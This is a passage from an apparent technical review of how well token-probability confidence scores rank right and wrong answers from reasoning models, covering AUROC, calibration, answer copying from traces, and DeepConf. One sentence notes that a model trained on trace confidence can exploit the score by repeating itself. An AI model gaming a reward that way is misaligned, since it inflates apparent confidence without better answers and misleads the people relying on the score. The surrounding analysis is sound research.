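| Eight models, MATH | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Eight models, BIG-Bench Hard | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek, BIG-Bench Hard | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Among the averaged scores, answer confidence does better than whole-trace confidence for all nine models on MATH and seven of the nine on BIG-Bench Hard, but for only two on GSM8K. None of the simple scores works well on GSM8K for the eight conventional models, and Li and colleagues suspect that models have overfitted to this old dataset. Their probabilities cluster near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the scores do little to separate the two.

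The DeepSeek rows are the most relevant to reasoning models. Answer confidence still separates right responses from wrong ones, but both whole-response scores fall below 0.5 on MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, so they rank wrong responses above right ones more often than not. However, the experiment allowed this model only 1,536 tokens for a MATH problem, which is short for a reasoning model, and it excluded responses that didn't reach an answer. The sample therefore contains only problems on which the model finished early, and a wrong response that finishes early may be unusually brief and fluent. The whole-response scores might improve with a higher token limit, so results from one model under a tight limit aren't enough to show that trace confidence is generally higher for reasoning models' wrong responses than for their right ones.

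The paper's summary reports whole-response AUROCs on MATH of 0.690 for the averaged score and 0.790 for the multiplied score, as averages over all the models. The individual results match these figures only when DeepSeek is excluded. With all nine models included, the averaged score drops to 0.65 and the multiplied score to 0.74. Both answer scores are then 0.75, so multiplying over the whole response no longer appears better than scoring only the answer.

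Each question contributes only one response to all of these AUROCs, so a score can do well just by being lower on hard questions. The AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen on MATH therefore doesn't imply that answer confidence can pick out the right response among 16 attempts at one problem. When Du and colleagues used answer confidence to choose among attempts, with the same model and problems from the same source, it improved on a single response by only about one point.

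That result is also low because selecting among the 16 attempts can matter only on problems where some are right and others are wrong. RewardMATH has one right and nine wrong solutions to every problem, so differences between scores are easier to see there than on a benchmark of the model's own attempts.

### Calibration gives a different order

Li and colleagues also measured calibration. Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts responses into 20 bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of responses. Zero is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, the errors were:

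| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, averaged | 0.493 | 0.777 |
| Response, averaged | 0.454 | 0.686 |
| Response, multiplied | 0.500 | 0.794 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.255 | 0.748 |

By design, the sample has equal numbers of right and wrong responses. A score that gave every response a confidence of 1 would therefore have an error of 0.5, and so would one that gave every response 0. The averaged answer probability comes close to giving every response 1. The multiplied response probability gives every response practically 0, because it is the product of several hundred probabilities.

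The averaged response probability looks slightly better calibrated than the answer score, probably because its values are less extreme and not because it contains more information about whether the answer is right. An ordinary token in a response might have a probability of about 0.95, which is a little closer to 0.5 than an answer score of 0.99.

The balanced sample also makes these scores look more miscalibrated than they would be in use. A model that is always fully confident and right 71% of the time has a calibration error of 0.29, but on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its error would be 0.5. A developer with some labeled examples could reduce the error by rescaling the scores, which doesn't change their order or their AUROC. Poor ranking is harder to fix, so AUROC is the better basis for choosing between answer and trace confidence.

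Li and colleagues estimate the marginal answer probability from a few influential tokens. On MATH, this estimate was better calibrated than the averaged answer probability for all nine models, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably for eight of them. For Qwen, its calibration error was 0.408 and its AUROC was 0.626.

### The end of the response or the answer itself?

Prabhudesai and colleagues looked for the part of a response where confidence tracks accuracy best. Their training method rewards low entropy over the whole response, and before training they measured how strongly negative entropy correlated with accuracy on three datasets when computed over different sets of tokens. They compared nine choices:

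- the first of several equal chunks of the response
- the last chunk
- the last ten tokens
- randomly chosen tokens
- everything after the marker that closes the reasoning
- the tokens after the box
- the tokens of the final answer
- the tokens of the final answer together with their earlier occurrences
- the tokens after an equals sign

Most choices had a positive correlation. The last chunk did much better than the first, and the last few tokens of the response had the highest correlations. The exact tokens of the final answer did poorly, whether or not their earlier occurrences were included. The researchers call this counterintuitive and conclude that low entropy on the answer tokens alone isn't enough.

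The introduction to the June 2025 version of the paper instead states that the correlation with accuracy is strongest for tokens near the end, "especially those corresponding to the final answer". The two statements conflict if "final answer" means the same thing in both, but in the introduction it may loosely mean the closing lines of the response. The later passage deserves more weight because it describes the comparison and names the strategies.

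A score over the last chunk may be more informative than a score over the boxed answer because it can also cover the model's first mention of the answer. In the response about Jane's apples, the model first writes "2" in the sentence "so 2 are left", with probability 0.90, and then repeats it in the box with probability 0.99. Any uncertainty about the number shows up at the first mention, since the model is mostly copying by the time it fills in the box.

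This still leaves a conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that scoring the answer tokens worked better than averaging over the whole response on MATH. The use of entropy can't explain the difference, because their average entropy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.793 over the answer tokens and 0.688 over the whole response.

The choice of statistic may explain part of it. If the correlations are ordinary Pearson correlations, they depend on the size of the scores, whereas AUROC depends only on their order. For example, four right responses might each have an answer entropy of 0.001, while three wrong ones have 0.01 and a fourth wrong one has 1. Every right response has lower entropy than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the correlation between negative entropy and correctness is only 0.39, because one response accounts for nearly all the variation in entropy. Answer entropies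 are likely to be skewed like this, with most values very close to zero and a few large ones. Averages over hundreds of tokens are less skewed, so skew reduces their correlation with correctness less.

The two studies also searched for the answer differently, and matching its tokens in the text can pick up the wrong occurrence. The correlation study is therefore good evidence for looking at the end of the response rather than the beginning, but weaker evidence that confidence on the answer tokens ranks responses badly.

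### The first token after the reasoning

*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower claim than *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes to it. The later paper cites it as finding that the entropies of trace tokens "are not informative at all" and that the entropy at the first answer token is preferable.

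Wang and colleagues wanted to know when a reasoning model can stop thinking. At each paragraph break in a trace, they inserted the marker that closes the reasoning and measured the entropy of the next token:

$$E_n = H\big(p(\cdot \mid x,\, r_1, \dots, r_n,\, \text{closing marker})\big)$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the paragraphs written so far. The model was also made to answer 128 times at the same points, which gave the share of correct answers. In the plotted traces, $E_n$ starts high, falls, and levels off at about the point where that share stops rising.

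For comparison, they measured the entropy of the next token at the same paragraph breaks without inserting the marker. This entropy was noisy and had no clear relation to accuracy. They suspect it reflects whether the model is in the middle of a step or about to begin a new one. The evidence consists of example plots of entropy at single positions, so it doesn't test trace confidence as an average over hundreds or thousands of tokens, where much of the noise would cancel out.

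The experiment also follows only one trace per question, comparing earlier points with later ones. It doesn't test whether $E_n$ is lower for a finished right response than for a finished wrong one. $E_n$ does work well on mathematics as a rule for when to stop reasoning. The program keeps a moving estimate of how much $E_n$ has varied recently and ends the reasoning when this falls below a threshold. On MATH500 and the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, this used 12% to 22% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy.

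The results were worse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On many of the questions the model couldn't solve, the entropy never settled, so the program used its full token budget. This saved no tokens, but it is encouraging for a confidence score because the model stayed uncertain where it was wrong. On some other questions, the share of correct answers started fairly high and declined as the model kept reasoning. The entropy on these questions often settled only after the best stopping point, so a stable, low value came with a worse answer than the model would have given earlier. The method saved no tokens over the full set of questions. The savings reported for GPQA-Diamond cover only questions that the model eventually answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

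*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* also tests a different use of entropy, which is choosing which sentences of a finished trace to keep. The researchers deleted parts of traces and checked whether six models could still reach the answer from what was left. When they removed at least half of the trace for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, keeping random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 40% to 79% for the lowest-entropy sentences and 60% to 89% for the highest-entropy ones. Entropy was therefore a poor guide to which sentences the model needed, though a sentence the model doesn't need can still help show whether the reasoning went wrong.

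In mathematical traces, numbers tend to have low entropy because few choices are plausible once the context requires a digit. Confidence averaged over the trace therefore depends partly on how much of the text is arithmetic, whether or not the arithmetic is correct.

A single token can stand in for the answer because of the chain rule. For a fixed trace $r$ and an answer with tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the entropy of the answer splits into a sum:

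$$H(A \mid r, x) = H(a_1 \mid r, x) + H(a_2 \mid a_1, r, x) + \dots$$

No token's entropy can be negative, so a high first-token entropy guarantees that the whole answer is uncertain. But the answer can also be uncertain when the first-token entropy is low. Suppose that each digit is a token and that, after a trace, the model gives 22 and 24 a probability of 0.5 each. The first token is always "2", so its entropy is zero, while the second token's entropy is 0.69.

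Such cases can't have been common in the experiments on MATH500. When Wang and colleagues replaced the first-token entropy with the average log-probability of the answer's first five tokens, the stopping rule performed about equally well but took five times as much computation. They expect the first token to be much less informative for code, where a long program follows it.

The first token after the closing marker also isn't always part of the answer, since a model may begin by summing up its reasoning. For two models released in early 2025, the signal was useful only with the words "The final answer:" added after the marker. Newer models didn't need these words, but adding them still improved the results slightly.

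## Why can a final answer look certain when it is wrong?

When a model writes its final answer, it is mostly copying a result from its reasoning trace, and it copies a wrong result as reliably as a right one. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calls this effect implicit answer conditioning. It largely explains how a wrong answer can have a probability of 0.99. Answer confidence could still be useful, because even when every score is close to 1, right answers may score slightly higher than wrong ones.

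### From conclusion to copy

Suppose a model misreads a ruler early in its trace, and the later steps build on the misreading and lead to 3 inches. Whether the trace states this result or only implies it, for example by setting up the subtraction, any other final answer would contradict the earlier text. The model therefore gives nearly all the probability to "3 inches".

If $c(r)$ is the conclusion of trace $r$, then the answer confidence of a response that states this conclusion is roughly:

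$$P(c(r) \mid x, r) = 1 - \varepsilon(r)$$

Here $\varepsilon(r)$ is the chance that the model writes something other than its own conclusion. The formula does not depend on whether $c(r)$ is correct. Answer confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones only if $\varepsilon(r)$ tends to be larger after a wrong trace.

Welch and colleagues illustrate this with a measurement question whose correct answer was 2 inches. The model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning. They computed the probability of "3 inches" after each token of the trace. It rose sharply as the trace settled on the wrong value and ended higher than when the model answered directly. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between models, uses the probability of the answer token as a confidence score but warns against treating it as a measure of the model's uncertainty before reasoning,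 for the same reason.

Welch and colleagues had a model reason about 200 problems and answer them, then repeat this several times with all the earlier text still in the conversation. The log-probability of the model's answer was clearly below zero in the first round but almost exactly zero from the second round on, which means a probability of almost 1, although the model was not becoming more accurate.

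### What reasoning does to the ranking

The main experiments used vision-language models, which take images as well as text. There were four instruction-following models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each tested with and without a prompt to reason first. A fifth, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. The models answered questions from four datasets:

- MathVista, mathematics problems with figures
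- OK-VQA, questions about photographs that require outside knowledge
- MMMU-Pro-Vision, expert-level questions presented as images
- Oxford-IIIT Pet, a classification task that served as a control because reasoning should help little

To measure how well a score ranks answers, the researchers used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). One discards answers in order, starting with the least confident, and plots the error rate of those that remain. Discarding at random leaves the error rate flat on average. The ratio compares the area between the score's curve and this flat line with the area that a perfect ranking would gain:

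$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area gained by the score}}{\text{area gained by a perfect ranking}}$$

A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1 and a random one has 0. A negative value means the more confident answers tend to be the wrong ones.

For example, take four answers that are, from least to most confident, wrong, right, wrong and right. After rejecting the zero, one, two and three least confident answers, the error rate among the rest is 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 0. A perfect ranking would give 1/2, 1/3, 0 and 0. Compared with a constant error rate of 1/2, the total improvement is 0.67 for the confidence score and 1.17 for the perfect ranking, so the PRR is 0.67/1.17, or about 0.57.

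The table shows the PRR for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning and with prompted reasoning, and for the version trained to reason. The entropy score is computed only from the final answer's tokens, and agreement is the share of ten sampled responses that give the most common answer.

| Dataset | Entropy, no reasoning | Entropy, prompted | Entropy, trained | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, prompted | Agreement, trained |
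|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, reasoning made the model much more accurate but made its answer confidence much less useful for finding mistakes. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% with prompting and to 80.3% in the trained version. Over the same three settings, the PRR of answer entropy fell from 0.413 to slightly below zero, so rejecting the trained model's least confident answers would have been no better than rejecting answers at random.

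The other models followed the same pattern. When the score was the probability of the whole answer, prompted reasoning lowered its PRR by 0.08 to 0.63 in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. Agreement improved in 12 of the 16 combinations, and the four exceptions were all on the pet photographs.

However, when the 8-billion-parameter model answered without reasoning, agreement ranked its answers less accurately than entropy did on all four datasets. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers tested agreement on the majority answer, which is right more often than a single response (73.6% versus 70.4% on MathVista with prompting).

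The effect was weaker on MMMU-Pro-Vision, especially for the model trained to reason. Averaging the answer's log-probability over ten sampled responses worked better after reasoning training (PRR 0.556) than before it (0.447), and better than agreement (0.455). One possible reason is that the benchmark's answers are single option letters. If a faulty calculation leads to a value that isn't among the options, the model still has to choose a letter, and its uncertainty may show in that choice.

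Each PRR also compares answers to different questions, so it measures how useful a score is for deciding when to abstain, not for choosing among attempts at one question. Welch and colleagues did not compute a confidence score over the traces, so their results are no evidence that trace confidence would have been more reliable.

### Is copying the cause?

Reasoning raised the token-based confidence scores for all groups of answers, including those that were wrong both before and after reasoning. On MathVista, the probability of the eventual answer climbed through the trace at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The researchers treat this as a sign of implicit answer conditioning.

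An equal average rise for right and wrong answers doesn't by itself make the ranking worse, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the order unchanged. The individual rises must also vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose two right answers start at 0.80 and two wrong ones at 0.70, and in each pair one score rises by 0.05 and the other by 0.19. Both pairs rise by 0.12 on average, but one wrong answer, now at 0.89, ranks above a right one at 0.85.

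Repeating an answer in the reasoning trace could raise the model's confidence in it, even when it is wrong. Across the models and datasets, confidence in the final answer was higher when the trace mentioned it more often, even among wrong answers only. Trace length can't explain the rise, because longer traces went with lower confidence. But these are correlations, and a model may repeat an answer more often because something else has already raised its confidence.

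The masking test is stronger evidence because it changes only the trace. The researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA responses from Qwen3-VL-8B in which the final answer also appeared in the trace. They masked every exact mention of the answer in the trace, kept the final answer fixed, and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

| PRR on OK-VQA | Answer probability | Answer entropy |
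|---|---|---|
| With the full trace | 0.141 | 0.071 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | 0.137 |
| Answer mentions masked | 0.475 | 0.329 |
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.481 |

When mentions of the answer in the reasoning trace are hidden, the model has to find the answer again from the photograph, the question and the rest of the trace. Hiding them closed about 94% of the gap to the result without reasoning for answer probability, compared with 63% for entropy. The gap is only a rough benchmark because the model gave somewhat different answers when it didn't reason.

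The masking test also helps rule out an explanation that doesn't involve copying. Reasoning may correct mainly the mistakes the model was unsure about, leaving those it was confident in all along, which would make the ranking worse. Masking changes no answers, so a change in which answers are wrong can't explain the improvement. It is also a poor explanation for the pet photographs, where prompted reasoning reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2% and the PRR of entropy still fell from 0.735 to 0.205.

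Random masking is a fairly weak control, because many of the tokens it hides are probably ordinary words that matter little to the answer. Hiding other candidate answers or important nouns would show more clearly whether mentions of the final answer have an effect that other important words don't.

The same test was much less conclusive on MathVista. Masking mentions of the answer raised the PRR of answer probability only from 0.115 to 0.200, far short of the 0.522 without reasoning. Random masking lowered it to −0.032, so hiding tokens seems to damage the calculation. In a mathematics trace, the answer's digits may also appear in an intermediate step, so masking them can remove working as well as the conclusion. The small recovery might mean that copying matters less in mathematics, or that the surrounding steps imply the number even when it is hidden, and this experiment can't distinguish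 the two.

The copying account doesn't explain every case, because reasoning can raise a model's confidence in its answer without supplying a conclusion to copy. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to say which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its trace wrongly listed bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) as a symptom, but the model then correctly chose bradycardia as the exception. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning.

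### How early models settle on an answer

Implicit answer conditioning requires a model to commit to an answer before stating it, and text-only reasoning models often commit long before. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) asked five models for a trial answer at each step of their traces on mathematics and science questions. Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one.

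These percentages probably overstate how early the model commits to an answer, because the trial answer can change after it first matches the final one. If the trial answers were 24, 22, 24 and 24, the method would treat the answer as reached at the first step. On multiple-choice questions, an early guess can also match by luck. Even so, a model that writes a good part of its trace after reaching the answer will have plenty of context to copy that answer from.

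Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured how much a model's answers varied at different points in its reasoning. They cut reasoning traces on competition mathematics problems at several points, added a sentence telling the model to conclude, and sampled eight continuations from each cut. For both DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 8B, the entropy of the eight answers fell as the cuts came later in the trace. At the end of the trace, entropy was low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

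The eight continuations share one trace, so their entropy doesn't measure agreement between independent responses, whose traces would also vary. Eight samples are also too few to detect small differences in confidence. If the model would repeat its answer with probability 0.99, all eight samples agree about 92% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero. With probability 0.999, they agree about 99% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models end up confident in wrong answers, but it can't show whether they are slightly less confident in wrong answers than in correct ones.

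Parts of a trace that the model has already abandoned can influence the answer too. Feng and colleagues took incorrect traces by DeepSeek R1, cut them off after the last failed attempt, and let the model continue. It reached the right answer 9.7% of the time, and 23.8% of the time when they deleted the failed attempt first. The experiment measured accuracy, not confidence.

A program that stops a model as soon as it looks confident can stop it on a wrong answer. Min and colleagues applied such a rule to finished traces, stopping at the first trial answer with a typical token probability above 0.95. Averaged over five models and five benchmarks, that answer was wrong 44% of the time. In 42% of these failures, the model reached the right answer by the end of the full trace. On the two benchmarks where they varied the threshold, none of the values they tried between 0.93 and 0.97 was both safe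 and efficient.

The rule checks the trace repeatedly and stops the first time the score crosses the threshold, so it selects for premature peaks in the score. The 44% is therefore not the error rate of finished answers with the same confidence. In the other 58% of failures, the full trace also ended with a wrong answer.

Waiting for three identical trial answers in a row was even worse, giving a wrong answer 64% of the time. Successive trial answers share most of their context, so a mistake early in the trace can produce all three. Agreement between independent responses can still give good results because each response starts again from the question, so a mistake in one need not appear in the others.

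Confidence was still useful as one check among several. Min and colleagues propose a stopping method that checks for repetitive reasoning, then requires trial answers to be both stable and confident. Removing the confidence requirement lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 60.2% to 53.7%.

### Near 1 is not the same as uninformative

A score is saturated when nearly all its values are close to its maximum, which in the earlier formula means that $\varepsilon(r)$ is small. A saturated score can still rank answers well. If every right answer scores 0.999 and every wrong one 0.990, the AUROC is a perfect 1. A score has lost its ranking when right answers no longer tend to score above wrong ones, which means that $\varepsilon(r)$ is unrelated to correctness.

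Welch and colleagues' calibration results show how far apart the two can be. For a score that is overconfident throughout its range, the expected calibration error is mean confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy back gives mean confidence. For the version of Qwen trained to reason, with the probability of the answer as the score, this gives:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied mean confidence | PRR |
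|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 80.3% | 0.189 | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| OK-VQA | 56.0% | 0.341 | 0.90 | 0.110 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 56.6% | 0.433 | 1.00 | 0.357 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 77.2% | 0.228 | 1.00 | 0.120 |

Confidence is close to 1 on three of the datasets, yet the PRR ranges from almost zero to 0.357. The PRR is highest on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where the score is almost completely saturated and has the largest calibration error. The score is least saturated on OK-VQA, but it ranks answers poorly there. On MathVista, the calibration error is lower than the non-reasoning model's 0.214, because constant high confidence produces less error when the model is right 80% of the time.

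In text-only experiments, confidence scores also saturate heavily, but they lose less of their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares direct and step-by-step answers to multiple-choice questions. The table lists two of the paper's models on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

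| Model and dataset | Change in answer entropy | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | −87% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | −93% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −54% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | −72% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Most of the uncertainty about the answer disappeared, but the AUROC fell by only 0.04 to 0.09 and stayed well above 0.5. Part of this drop may have come from a change in which answers were wrong, since reasoning raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on MMLU from 54.6% to 77.4%.

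To avoid that problem when measuring calibration, Fu and colleagues looked only at questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Calibration error rose with reasoning for all seven models they tested on MMLU, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Over all the questions, the error fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini because their accuracy also improved.

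They also found that confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This narrows the gap between the two, but right answers can still score higher. In one of their examples, a coherent but mistaken argument led a model to give a wrong option a probability of 94%. That looks like certainty, but it is still lower than the 99%-plus that correct reasoning typically gave.

Answer confidence can therefore be badly overconfident and still rank responses well, as it did in some of the mathematics experiments described earlier. For instance, its AUROC was about 0.82 when Li and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model on MATH. That result doesn't contradict the near-zero PRR on MathVista, because the two come from different models, tasks and ways of selecting responses. The results may differ because of the kind of mistake involved. If a model misreads a figure, every later step can be consistent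 with the misreading, and nothing in the trace need make the final answer less certain. A faulty derivation may leave inconsistencies, such as two methods that give different results.

A model's stated confidence can reflect those unresolved points in its reasoning more directly. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The reasoning models' calibration also improved as the trace went on, which the researchers attribute to exploring alternatives and backtracking. But asking a model for its confidence doesn't always help. When Welch and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether its MathVista answers were correct, the PRR of the probability it gave to "yes" rose from 0.473 to 0.557 with prompted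 reasoning but was only 0.291 in the version trained to reason.

Saturation can still damage a ranking indirectly, because other effects can easily outweigh small differences between scores. If right and wrong answers typically score 0.009 apart, the choice between writing 8/5 and 1.6 can affect the score more than whether the value is correct. Rounding can also erase the differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 and 0.9999 are both stored as 1. Their logarithms, about −0.001 and −0.0001, remain distinct. A program that ranks saturated scores should compute and store log-probabilities with enough precision, and rank by those.

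## Why can a whole trace look certain when it is wrong?

Trace confidence measures how predictable the text is to the model, and a mistaken argument can be as predictable as a sound one. Most of a trace is grammar, numbers copied from earlier lines and routine algebra, which a capable model writes with high probability whether or not the argument is correct. The error may lie in one short step, and if it is a common error, the model may assign that step a high probability too.

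### What the average measures

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, sorted 45.9 million tokens by entropy. The tokens came from three reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, run on seven datasets. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total entropy. Among the tokens that added most, the most common were transition words such as "Wait" and "But", although the researchers listed only complete English words, which excluded digits and symbols.

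Average entropy is therefore roughly the share of uncertain tokens multiplied by their typical entropy. If 5% of a trace's tokens have an entropy of 1.5 and the rest are near zero, the average is about 0.075, and doubling the share of uncertain tokens doubles it. Guan and colleagues call the average a "soft count" of transition words. A false step adds almost nothing to this count if its tokens have low entropy.

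Leaving out the predictable tokens may not change much, because they contribute so little. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores a trace by its least likely tokens, on the grounds that many of the others are generic. Averaging log-probabilities over the full trace instead gave almost the same rankings, with a correlation of 0.983. Self-certainty, by contrast, gives predictable tokens the largest values, so a high share of routine text raises the average.

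Even text unrelated to the question can determine a trace's confidence score. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 model 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is. They kept each answer fixed, filled the space for reasoning with "1, 2, 3, 4" and so on for up to 20,000 tokens, and checked that the model would still have given the same answer. As the counting grew longer, average log-probability, entropy and self-certainty all moved toward the values typical of counting. Familiar wording can also raise a score, which is probably why perplexity did worse than chance on RewardMATH. A model trained on trace confidence can exploit the same weakness by repeating itself.

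### A mistake that outscores its correction

Suppose that a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The correct answer is $50, because $40 is 80% of the original price. A common mistake is to take 20% of the sale price and add it back. Here is a response that does so, with made-up probabilities:

| Token | 20% | of | 40 | is | 8 | , | so | the | price | was | 48 | . |
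|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The argument goes wrong at "40", which has a probability of 0.90, higher than that of the harmless word "price". Everything after the mistake, including the arithmetic, is consistent with it.

Another response starts with the same six tokens, mistake included, but then continues like this:

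| Token | wait | , | 40 | is | 80% | , | so | the | price | was | 50 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The scores for the two complete responses are:

| | Answers 48 (wrong) | Answers 50 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.97 | −5.83 |
| Number of tokens | 12 | 18 |
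| Average log-probability | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Typical token probability | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the answer, given the trace | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Trace confidence is clearly higher for the wrong response, and answer confidence can't separate the two. The word "wait" alone contributes −3.00, about half of the second response's total. Both responses contain the same mistake, so the difference comes entirely from how they continue, and the one that corrects the mistake scores lower. In a trace of thousands of tokens, one "wait" would barely change the average, but reasoning models write many of them.

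### DeepConf looks for the weakest stretch

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, give two reasons for moving away from the average over the whole trace. It can hide a local breakdown among thousands of confident tokens, and a program can't compute it until the trace is finished, which is too late to save any computation. Their method, DeepConf, starts from a measure they call token confidence:

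$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

Here $p_t^{(1)}, \dots, p_t^{(k)}$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens at position $t$, and $k$ is a small number such as 20. When the model gives one token nearly all the probability, the other $k - 1$ have tiny probabilities, so $C_t$ is high. If $k$ covered the whole vocabulary, $C_t$ would equal self-certainty plus the constant $\log V$, so the two would rank responses identically.

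DeepConf averages token confidence over a window of $w$ tokens, usually 2,048, that slides along the response. The lowest-window score is the smallest of these averages:

$$S_{\text{low}} = \min_{t}\ \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} C_i$$

Suppose token confidence is 10 for one stretch of 2,048 tokens in a 20,480-token response and 15 everywhere else. The overall average falls only to 14.5, but the lowest-window score falls to 10. A less extreme version averages the lowest 10% of windows. The tail score averages only the last 2,048 tokens, because poor reasoning near the end can lead to a wrong answer even after a good start.

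To test these scores, Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 responses per problem. They repeatedly drew 512 of them, kept the most confident 10% or 90%, and took a vote weighted by confidence. With the tail score and the 10% setting, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 83.9% accuracy on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), compared with 69.6% for a majority vote. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 97.0% for a majority vote and 91.8% for single responses.

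The averages over all 23 combinations of models and datasets are less dramatic:

| Responses used in the vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512, unweighted | 83.0% |
| All 512, weighted by the whole-response average | 83.0% |
| Top 10% by the first tenth of the response | 81.9% |
| Top 10% by the whole-response average | 83.9% |
| Top 10% by the lowest window | 84.4% |
| Top 10% by the last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

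Discarding responses helps more than the choice of score does. Selecting by the plain average gains 0.9 points over a majority vote, and selecting by the lowest window adds another 0.5. That half point comes from one combination of model and benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, where the lowest window gave 92.0% and the plain average gave 80.3%. Across the other 22 combinations, the two scores give nearly the same average accuracy. These results are therefore weak evidence that local breakdowns are a better guide than the overall average.

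The 80.3% is also the clearest case of confident wrong reasoning in a large model. Keeping only the most confident tenth of responses, ranked by plain average confidence, solved nearly four fewer problems out of 30 than a majority vote, which got 92.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confidence concentrating on an incorrect answer, and recommend keeping 90% of responses when stability matters more than the average gain.

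An advantage of the window score is that a program can monitor it as the model writes. DeepConf lets 16 responses run to the end, uses them to set a threshold, and stops any later response whose current window falls below it. It also stops drawing responses once an answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On the 2025 AIME, the two rules together cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by 84.7% with no loss of accuracy, compared with a majority vote that always used all 512 responses. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, the confidence threshold alone saved about 30% of tokens, and both rules together saved 67%. For the DeepSeek model, the savings were 57% and 78%.

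### Longer responses have lower minimums

A score based on the lowest window may mostly measure response length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this on 8,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16 for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. The AUROCs below compare right and wrong responses to the same problem and exclude responses that hit the 8,192-token limit without an answer.

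| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window of 2,048 tokens | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

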